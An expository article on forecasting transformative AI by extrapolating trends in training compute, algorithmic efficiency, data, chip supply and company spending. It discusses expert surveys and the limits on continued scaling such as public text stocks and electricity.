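# Forecasting transformative AI by extrapolating measured trends in machine learning

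## What is being forecast, and why measured trends are used

Some researchers try to forecast when artificial intelligence will transform the economy using a method called trend extrapolation. They collect past figures on the computing power, data and algorithms that go into AI models, and on the models' test scores. Then they fit a curve to the figures and extend it to estimate future values. The method is appealing because others can check each part of the forecast, but past growth does not guarantee future growth.

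### Transformative AI

Many of these forecasters aim at transformative AI, a term that Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that now goes by the name Coefficient Giving. He gave two definitions. On the rough one, transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The more detailed one lists three kinds of system, any of which would do:

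- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some further technology that people come to credit as the main driver of such a transition;
- AI that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of the world's wages;
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology that is itself AI and becomes the main driver of such a transition.

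Karnofsky concedes that the list is far from precise and that neither definition strictly implies the other. To qualify, a system must have large effects, but it need not closely resemble a person. A system that could only read papers, form hypotheses and design experiments might qualify if it sped up science enough, even if it lacked most human abilities.

Other writers use "transformative AI" more loosely. *Defining unpacking transformative AI* complains that some mean change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, while others mean change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy later published a note stressing that it meant the larger kind. AI could match the impact of electricity without ever matching that of the industrial revolution, so the two meanings need different forecasts.

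Even once the size of the change is settled, a forecast date can refer to any of three events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes the existence of a capability, its deployment and the transformation of society. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when the capability enters widely used products and working routines. Transformation begins when productivity, jobs or national security measurably change. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on work before 2045 may therefore both be right. Productivity gains from electricity, for example, came decades after American factories adopted it.

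Karnofsky's definitions cover more than one of these events. The rough definition concerns the effect on society, and requires a far larger effect than the first measurable one. The criterion about jobs and wages concerns capability. Systems able to do the work at the right price would meet it as soon as they existed, even if no firm used them. A forecaster who extrapolates computing power and test scores gets a date for the capability. To date any later event, the forecaster also needs an argument about adoption.

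### The trouble with expert surveys

The obvious alternative to extrapolating trends is to ask the people who build AI. Müller and Bostrom (2016) did this in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, and their median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The research group AI Impacts has run a larger series of surveys since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the survey team fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

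Some survey respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. In the 2023 round, the even-odds year was 2047 for tasks but 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the two dates should be close. The first and newest rounds show a similar gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the first round, gives about 45 years for all tasks and 122 for all occupations. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the newest round, from December 2024, gives 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

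A subtler difference in wording also changed the answers. In 2023, half of the respondents were asked in what year AI would reach a given probability of being able to do all tasks, and the other half were asked how probable this was by a given year. The 50% date was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. Respondents were assigned to the groups at random, so a difference in expertise is unlikely to explain the gap.

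Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap between the answers about tasks and those about occupations. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupations question came after they had thought about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Some respondents may also have had adoption in mind, although both questions carried the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

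Sarma and colleagues get this point wrong. They disclose in their preface that large language models did the primary drafting and human researchers checked and revised it, but two errors about the survey remained. They write that the occupations estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability, which the instruction just quoted rules out. In a later chapter, they also describe the tasks question as if it were Müller and Bostrom's, where machines need only carry out most professions as well as a typical human. The tasks question requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply, which is much harder. Their account would make the 69-year gap look like a real lag between capability and deployment, when it may be largely an effect of wording.

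Karnofsky had a more basic objection to the surveys of his day. He thought that respondents were answering off the cuff, without breaking the problem into parts, and that they might be projecting past progress without allowing for the field's growing funding and workforce. The later record gives him some support. The even-odds year for all tasks barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, but fell to 2047 in 2023.

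The survey's lead author replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings. Some of the false precision also comes from reporting a single headline year. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting two points instead, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible. This conveys the uncertainty better, but it doesn't show which assumption produced the answer. An extrapolation at least has separate parts, so a critic can dispute the growth rate without disputing the rest.

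In 2016 Karnofsky also looked at trend extrapolation and found "little to go on". The most relevant work he knew of estimated when affordable computers would match the processing power of a human brain, and he thought that date had little bearing on what AI would be able to do. Ten years later, the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) described a decade of fairly steady growth in computing power and the efficiency of algorithms.

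### Four claims

To get from such records to a date for transformative AI, a forecaster needs four things to be true:

1. The inputs to AI development grow at regular rates.
2. Performance follows the inputs by a stable relation.
3. Some level of performance is enough for transformation.
4. Nothing breaks claims 1 to 3 before AI systems reach that level.

The claim that inputs grow regularly is the easiest to check, because past growth is on record. It would be false if the inputs grew in unpredictable jumps, or if the trend looked smooth only because the plotted models were chosen to fit it. There is some reason to expect smooth progress in algorithms, because Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains mostly to many small changes and less to rare breakthroughs.

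The relation between inputs and performance usually takes the form of a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and compute. Genewein and colleagues call these laws highly predictive over a limited range, but also cite cases in which simple ones broke down. Forecasts could also fail less visibly, if error kept falling as predicted but the abilities that employers would pay for did not improve, or if developers began to get performance from something other than these inputs. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more computing power when it answers. Extrapolating performance from training compute alone would miss those gains or wrongly attribute them to training compute.

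No measurements directly show what level of performance is enough for the transformation, since it hasn't happened yet. AI systems could beat skilled people on every available test and still be unable to run a laboratory or a company, because they lacked some ability that the tests leave out. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues called capabilities "jagged" because leading systems answered expert questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count the objects in a picture. Even very capable systems might not be enough if a few tasks that still needed humans held back the rest of the economy. Forecasters have to settle what level is enough by argument and judgement, so they still rely on some of the expert opinion they hoped to do without.

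Sarma and colleagues largely assume that the present trajectory will persist, but they note that a technical plateau, a shortage of compute, tighter credit, public backlash or regulation might end it. AI research has slumped before, in periods known as AI winters. Bengio and colleagues find it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research itself. If progress does accelerate, the extrapolated date would be too late.

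The uncertainty in these claims compounds. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about 41%. If one of them fails, transformative AI may still arrive, but the extrapolated trend no longer supports the forecast date.

### The inputs and the arithmetic

The three inputs that matter are compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the amount of calculation, which researchers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic steps; training compute is the total used to train one model. Data is the text, code, images and other material from which the model learns. Algorithms are the design of the model and the procedure for training it. Algorithms have no natural unit, so researchers measure algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when less training compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

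Suppose that training compute grows fivefold every year. On an ordinary graph the last year dwarfs all the others. Taking logarithms straightens the curve, because multiplying by 5 each year turns into adding log₁₀ 5, or about 0.70, each year:

log₁₀ C(t) = a + b·t

In the trend line log₁₀ C = a + bt, C is training compute, t is time in years and a is the line's level at the start. The forecaster plots each model at its release date and chooses a and b to fit the line to the points, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared vertical gaps. Extending the line gives the forecast. The slope b gives the growth factor per year, g = 10ᵇ, and the doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 / log g. For g = 5, the doubling time is 12 × 0.301 / 0.699, or about 5.2 months.

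If algorithmic efficiency also improves threefold a year, a result that took 10²⁴ FLOP last year takes a third of that today. A developer with five times last year's compute can then do what would have taken fifteen times last year's compute with last year's methods. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. The growth factors multiply, so their orders of magnitude (factors of ten) add.

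| Illustrative rates | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 0.48 | 7.6 months |
| Effective compute | 15× | 1.18 | 3.1 months |

The rates in the table are round numbers that illustrate the arithmetic, not measurements. Genewein and colleagues do a similar calculation with their own estimates, multiplying 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending on it and 3 for better algorithms. They round the result, 11.25, down to 10 and warn that the true figure could be significantly larger or smaller. They include no factor for data, and so implicitly assume that the supply of data keeps up. They discuss a shortage of good training data separately, as an obstacle that models might overcome by learning from data they generate themselves.

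An error in the growth rate changes the forecast amount of effective compute much more than it changes the forecast date of transformative AI. Over ten years, growth of 15× a year yields 58 times as much effective compute as growth of 10× a year. But if transformative AI required a millionfold increase, it would be 5.1 years away at the faster rate and 6 years away at the slower one. Uncertainty about the required increase affects the date more. If the requirement is uncertain by six orders of magnitude, the possible dates spread over about five years, even when the forecaster knows the 15× rate exactly.

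### A trend is not a mechanism

A decade of steady growth is fair evidence about the next two or three years but weak evidence about the next twenty, because a fitted line doesn't show what caused the growth. Spending on compute, for example, grew because companies expected a return on it, and the growth can stop within a budget cycle if they stop expecting one.

Exponential growth in anything physical or financial also has to end. Spending of $100 billion that grew 2.5-fold a year would reach about $950 trillion after ten years, several times what the world economy produces in a year. Genewein and colleagues anticipate doubts about spending and answer that cheaper hardware and better algorithms alone would still cut the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. This is a good reason to expect existing abilities to become cheap and widespread, but a weaker reason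 to expect new ones.

The end of a trend is hard to predict because the slowdown becomes visible late. Many growing quantities follow an S-shaped curve. In the standard version, the logistic, the growth rate is k(1 − x/L), where k is the initial rate, x the present size and L the ceiling. When x has reached a tenth of L, the growth rate is still nine-tenths of its initial value. In scattered data, that may be indistinguishable from a straight line on a logarithmic plot. At fivefold growth a year, extrapolating that line would exceed the ceiling in less than a year and a half. To estimate L, forecasters need evidence from outside the series, on chips, electricity, data and money.

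The same difficulty arises when growth speeds up. If AI systems accelerate AI research, the growth rate will rise as the systems improve, and a straight line on the logarithmic plot will be too low. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to eventually slow this growth, making the curve S-shaped. But they add that the automation of AI research has only just begun, and the point at which frictions will take hold is unknown.

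## Records of training compute, chips and spending

Forecasters need records of the inputs to AI to test whether they grow at regular rates. Developers rarely publish how many FLOP they used to train a model, so researchers estimate most of the entries. The research group Epoch AI compiled the best-known collection. According to *AI scaling*, an index of the group's work, its public database covered over 3,700 models in November 2026, the oldest from 1950.

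### Estimating the compute behind one model

Researchers can work from the model or from the hardware. The formula that starts from the model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training run. The 6 comes from counting arithmetic steps. To process one token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 FLOP. It then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more.

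Meta's Llama 3.1 405B dates from July 2024 and is an old model by now, but Meta published enough about it to check the estimate. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's own figure, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), is also 3.8 × 10²⁵. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, since Meta very probably used the same formula. A better check starts from the hardware:

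C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips sustain in practice. They lose the rest waiting for data or for one another. Meta reported about 30.8 million chip-hours on the H100 and utilisation of 38–43%. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip with a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second in the relevant number format. At 40% utilisation, those chip-hours amount to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 16% more than the first estimate. Some of them may have been used for restarts or later stages of training, which the first estimate leaves out.

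Few developers publish all the figures needed to calculate training compute. Some models use only part of the network for each token, so the calculation must count only the active parameters, a number the developer may not reveal. When both the parameter count and the number of training tokens are secret, researchers estimate compute from the hardware instead, guessing the number of chips from press reports or electricity use. These guesses can easily be wrong by a factor of two. An error of that size is tolerable when measuring a trend, because it equals only five or six months of growth at 4.5-fold a year. But the estimated slope will be wrong if the errors drift in one direction, for instance if researchers underestimate new models with few published details more than they did the well-documented old ones.

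### Why the published growth rates differ

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, published the first influential trend line for training compute in *AI and Compute* (2018). They plotted about fifteen well-known systems, from the 2012 image classifier AlexNet to the 2017 Go program AlphaGo Zero, and found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown about 11.5× a year.

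Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), collected roughly ten times as many systems and found slower growth. They divided the history of machine learning into three eras. Before about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, about as fast as chips improved. With the rise of deep learning, the method behind all of today's leading systems, the doubling time fell to about six months. From late 2015 they saw a separate group of large-scale models, mostly from big companies, that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as their contemporaries and doubled about every ten months. They regarded this last division as speculative, because it is unclear which models count as large-scale and the gap between the groups might be noise.

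By June 2024, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* reported that the training compute of frontier models had grown 4–5× a year from 2010 to May 2024, doubling every five to six months. A frontier model here is one that was among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. Epoch AI found similar growth among recent language models and leading companies' models, so the separate, slower trend for the biggest models had largely disappeared.

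Amodei and Hernandez got a much higher rate partly because their sample was small. With fifteen points, the slope depends heavily on the last few, and AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than almost anything else of its day. Their period was also unusual because laboratories went from training record-setting models on as few as two graphics chips in 2012 to using hundreds or thousands at once five years later, a jump they could make only once. The rate also depends on which models are included. Sevilla and colleagues' data yield growth of about 4× a year for ordinary models since 2010 and about 2.3× for the large-scale group.

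Such differences in growth rate compound over a decade. AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months from there, the largest training run of July 2024 would have used more than 10³⁰ FLOP, tens of thousands of times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Growth of 4.5× a year gives 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly less than Meta used. The second comparison is a weaker test, though, because Epoch AI fitted the slower rate to data that already ran to May 2024.

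### Spending, price-performance and time

A developer can increase training compute by buying more chips, getting faster chips for the same money, running them for longer or using them more efficiently. The growth factors for these four sources multiply, so in principle one can also use the hardware formula to work out how much each contributed to the annual 4–5× growth.

Rising spending accounts for the largest part of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training a frontier model had grown 2–3× a year for eight years, which is roughly half to three-quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

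Price-performance, the computing work obtained per dollar of hardware, has improved more slowly. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This agrees with Epoch AI's earlier finding that the cost of leading AI supercomputers doubled every 13 months and their performance every nine months. At those rates, cost grew 1.9× a year and performance 2.5×, so performance per dollar grew about 1.3× a year.

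Multiplying 2–3× by 1.3× gives 2.6–3.9×, short of the 4–5× to be explained. Lower-precision number formats may explain much of the gap. Epoch AI found that, in a set of 47 chips, speed at a fixed format doubled every 2.3 years, and switching from 32-bit numbers to specialised 16-bit arithmetic made chips about ten times faster on top of that. Spread over eight years, a tenfold gain adds another 33% a year. Developers cannot repeat it indefinitely, because each halving of the format leaves fewer digits. It is unclear how much of this gain the 1.3× figure already includes, and the estimates come from different sets of models.

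Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training runs for notable models had also lengthened, by about 1.2× a year since 2010. Growth in training cost already includes this, because a longer run ties up the chips for longer, so multiplying the two would count the lengthening twice. Run length is a separate factor only when "spending" means the purchase price of the cluster. It also has a practical limit, because a developer who starts a very long run commits to chips and methods that will be out of date by the end.

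Developers who rent AI chips have recently been getting less computation per dollar. By May 2026, the hourly rental price had risen about 30% since the start of the year, which Epoch AI attributed to OpenAI and Anthropic competing for scarce capacity. New chips still do more computation per dollar of purchase price, but developers who rent them don't necessarily benefit.

### Chips, data centres and company accounts

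Few developers disclose what went into a training run, so Epoch AI also measures the supply of computing hardware. Its chip-sales database, described in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, draws on financial reports and company disclosures. To add up different chips, researchers convert each one to H100-equivalents according to its peak speed. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running by then, because buyers need some months to install them.

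The capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. It grew about 6× in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 met the demand that followed ChatGPT's release. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a gap between product generations. Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter, according to Epoch AI.

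Company spending gives a rough check on the chip figures. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts the capital spending of Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft at $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. If each dollar also bought 30% more computing power, the companies would have added about 2.8× as much new capacity. This agrees reasonably well with the chip figures, considering that capital spending also pays for land, buildings and power equipment. Spending has so far grown faster than Epoch AI expected in May, when it assumed that growth would continue at about 70% a year.

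The size of the largest single data centre matters because concentrating chips on one site makes very large training runs easier. Epoch AI finds that the record size has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1, built by Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), held about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Meta's Prometheus held about 760,000 in May 2026. If all construction stays on schedule, the record would reach 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion site in January 2028, a slightly slower pace of doubling about every eight and a half months.

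The clearest record for a single developer is OpenAI's, because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures to chips using Nvidia's specifications and assumptions about which generations OpenAI had installed. It estimated about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which is growth of about 4× a year. Dividing OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16 billion by plausible rental prices gives a broadly similar number.

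It is uncertain whether OpenAI's total should include the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. OpenAI does not control those chips, and counting them might add around 25%. The uncertainty is much greater for developers inside larger companies. Google does not publish how it divides its chips between research, cloud customers and products such as advertising, so Google DeepMind might have had anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026).

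Anthropic's accounts became available when it prepared to go public. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Annual growth varied around the fourfold average. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) gives $7.33 billion for 2025, three times the 2024 figure, which implies that spending grew more than fivefold in 2024.

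The growth rates from these records cover different things and different periods:

| What grew | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier models | 4–5× | 2010 to May 2024 |
| OpenAI's computing capacity | about 4× | end of 2023 to end of 2025 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | about 4× | 2023 to third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | about 3× | recent years |
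| Capacity of the largest data centre | about 3.3× | August 2024 to May 2026 |
| New AI chip capacity sold worldwide | about 2.5× | 2024 to 2026 |
| Capital spending of five technology companies | about 2.2× | third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 |

OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the world's supply of chips has grown, which requires taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI put their combined share at 15–20% of working capacity at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, a 20% share would double in about two and a half years. Their share cannot exceed 100%, so the two growth rates would eventually have to converge, whatever happened to demand.

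Spending is also an imperfect measure of compute. At the usual rate of hardware improvement, a company that spends four times as much gets about five times the compute. If the price of compute instead rises 30%, it gets only about three times as much. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of its successor, possibly well above the normal price, so its fourfold growth in spending probably overstates the recent growth in its compute.

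### Gaps since 2025

None of these newer series measures a model's training compute. Epoch AI observes that OpenAI's capacity has grown at roughly the same rate as the older trend in training compute, 4–5× a year, but warns that it has limited data on closed frontier models beyond early 2025. OpenAI set a precedent for withholding such data in 2023, when it left the model's size, hardware and training compute out of its technical report on GPT-4. A figure of 4–5× a year for 2026 is therefore an extrapolation of a trend that nobody has been able to measure well for almost two years.

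At least one model, OpenAI's GPT-5, appears to be an exception to the growth in training compute. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Later that year, without figures from OpenAI, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, though it was more capable. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI had started from a smaller model and put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. This was the quicker way to improve a model at the time. Epoch AI did not expect the reversal to last.

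GPT-5 would not change a chart of record-breaking training runs, because its training compute would fall below the record. On a chart of the compute used to train each company's best model, OpenAI's line would turn down. A forecaster who used the second chart to predict capability would have expected GPT-5 to be worse than its predecessor.

Reinforcement learning also makes compute harder to count. Producing one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and learning from it takes about 6 more. Suppose a developer has the model make ten attempts at each task and trains only on the best one. Each token in the chosen attempt then requires 10 × 2 + 6 = 26 FLOP per parameter. A researcher who multiplied the training tokens by 6 would miss more than three-quarters of the work. A researcher who used the hardware formula and assumed the 40% utilisation typical of ordinary training could overcount,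 because chips usually run at lower utilisation when they generate text.

Developers use much of the compute for a new model outside its final training run, including for testing ideas on small models, generating training data with older models, and runs they abandon. An analysis from March 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, concludes that final training runs account for a minority of research and development compute spending. If that share shrinks, training compute can grow slowly even while a company's total compute grows fast. For example, a developer that quadrupled its total compute in a year but cut the share for its largest run from 20% to 10% would only double the compute used for that run.

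Inference compute, the work of running a trained model, competes for the same chips. It affects capability as well as sales, because many models now answer better when they work on a problem for longer. FLOP counts are a poor measure of inference capacity, since the speed at which a chip generates text depends heavily on its memory. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6× in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6×.

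### Whether training compute is still the right series

Training compute is still the natural series to use for the years up to 2024, because developers got most of their gains in that period from larger initial training runs, and enough of them published the details to build the series. Unlike the alternatives, it can also be compared with the requirements in models of when transformative AI will arrive, which are usually given in training FLOP.

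For the years since, the compute a developer uses for research and development may be a better guide. It includes experiments and reinforcement learning, and company accounts now give some basis for estimating it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, up from at least $1.2 billion a year earlier. Spending in this category grew almost fivefold, while total compute spending grew less than fourfold. The category is still too broad, because it includes everyday use of Anthropic's model, Claude, by its own staff. Anthropic also treats its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides spending between this category and other uses, so the estimate could be quite inaccurate.

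OpenAI has proposed measuring the result of training instead. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next token is, on average, as uncertain as picking among ten equally likely tokens. OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. It tested each model before any reinforcement learning, using the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

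In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI testing organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted the series with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. OpenAI may have begun much larger training runs, found better algorithms or obtained better data, but the curve alone is not enough to distinguish these causes. The second line also covers less than a year, and other developers cannot run the same test without OpenAI's private code.

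Perplexity reflects improvements in algorithms that a count of FLOP leaves out. For this reason, a METR staff member who writes as Tenobrus thought it a much better guide than compute alone, though perhaps not exactly the right one (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). But perplexity is an outcome of training, so a forecaster who extrapolates it has no independent way to tell when the trend will end. Chips, electricity and money have limits that people can investigate, which is a good reason to keep projecting compute, provided that the forecaster starts from a developer's total compute and states what share of it will go into training.

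## Studies of whether the inputs can keep growing

Supply studies try to determine how long compute, data and spending can keep growing, which past growth does not show. For each input, researchers estimate how much exists or how fast suppliers could produce more. They then project how much developers will need and look for the year when demand would exceed supply.

The date when data runs out depends little on the size of the supply, because demand grows exponentially. If developers need 2.4 times as much data each year, a supply ten times larger lasts only 2.6 years longer.

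### The stock of public text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, applied this method to the public, human-written text on which developers train language models. Their revised version, from 2024, starts with the indexed web, the pages that search engines can find:

stock = pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte

One estimate of the amount of text on the web assumes 250 billion pages, based on the size of Google's index. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. These figures imply about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that treats each figure as uncertain gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

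Villalobos and colleagues then adjusted for quality and repetition. Experiments with filtering suggested that only 10–40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on. Developers can also train on the same text several times, which the researchers treated as equivalent to having three to five times as much text. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a shorter article on the revised study, puts the resulting "effective stock" at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Since this figure includes repetitions, it corresponds to about 60 to 100 trillion tokens of distinct text.

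The researchers projected demand in two ways. In one, they fitted a trend to about 80 language models and found that datasets had grown 2.4× a year. Starting from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, that rate leads to about 330 trillion in 2028. In the other, they worked out the need for data from projected training compute, using a rule that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022: for a given amount of compute, the best model results from about 20 training tokens per parameter. Substituting N = D/20 into the formula C = 6ND gives

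D = √(20C/6)

so a hundredfold increase in compute requires only ten times as much data. The two projections agree closely until about 2030, when the second begins to slow because the researchers expected limits on compute. Giving them equal weight, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that a single training run would use the whole stock in 2028, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2032. That run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

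The date is earlier if developers use more than the recommended 20 tokens per parameter. Many do, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. At five times the recommended ratio, the stock of text lasts until 2027. At a hundred times, it would have lasted only until 2025.

The original 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens because it assumed that good training data had to be about half books, scientific papers and similar material. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could do better than such collections, and that repeating text during training did little harm. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than the 2022 version had counted in total. The 2022 estimate was wrong mainly about which text was useful, and new training methods could make the revised estimate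 wrong in the same way.

Producing more human text would not help much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would write about 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Text from social media and private messages could raise the raw stock to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but using it would delay the exhaustion of the stock by only about a year and a half, even if developers could overcome the legal and privacy problems.

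### Repeated, synthetic and self-generated data

The allowance for repetition is based on experiments that Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2023. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), they found that training on the same text up to four times barely reduced performance, but the benefit of further repetition shrank quickly.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how much a developer with plenty of compute could gain from a fixed amount of text. With ordinary methods, too many passes over the text made the model worse because it memorised the text. The researchers got better results by penalising large parameter values much more strongly, which discourages memorising, and by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. They estimated that, with unlimited compute, the ordinary method would need 5.17 times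 as much text to match the result. Their main experiments used only 200 million tokens, but Llama 3's dataset was 75,000 times larger. Even if the gain holds at that scale, demand for text growing 2.4× a year would offset it in just under two years.

Developers can also have existing models write new training text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters to compare such synthetic text with ordinary web text. With large datasets, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same error 5–10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Used alone, rephrased pages were no better than web text, and invented textbooks were clearly worse. The ordinary pages were unfiltered, so a developer that already filters its data would probably gain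 less.

One danger of synthetic text is model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output lose the rarer features of human writing. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) concludes from earlier research that synthetic text has to stay grounded in source documents. If so, synthetic text lets developers get more training data from the human text they have, but does not replace human text.

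Reinforcement learning changes the problem more, because the model generates most of its own training material. Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems and answers, from which the model generated trillions of tokens. Compute used this way can grow without the matching growth in human text that the square-root formula requires. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is uncertain how far the resulting skills carry over to other work.

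The 2026–2032 range therefore remains a reasonable forecast of when public text will run out, but a poor forecast of when training compute will stop growing. Villalobos and colleagues themselves expected developers to find other sources of data in time.

### Four limits on a training run in 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) extends the method to electricity, chips, data and latency (the unavoidable delays in a computation). If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year from about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, they would reach 2 × 10²⁹ in 2030. The paper estimates the largest run each limit would allow.

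Epoch AI's calculation for electricity starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP takes 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to halve the power needed, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Meta's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts, which is about six times what a large aluminium smelter uses.

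Epoch AI expected the power capacity of American data centres to grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030. Other computing would use 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. If the leading company controlled a third of that and devoted 80% of its share to one training run, the run would have 8 gigawatts, probably spread over several sites. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but new transmission lines take about ten years, and the average wait for a grid connection had reached five years.

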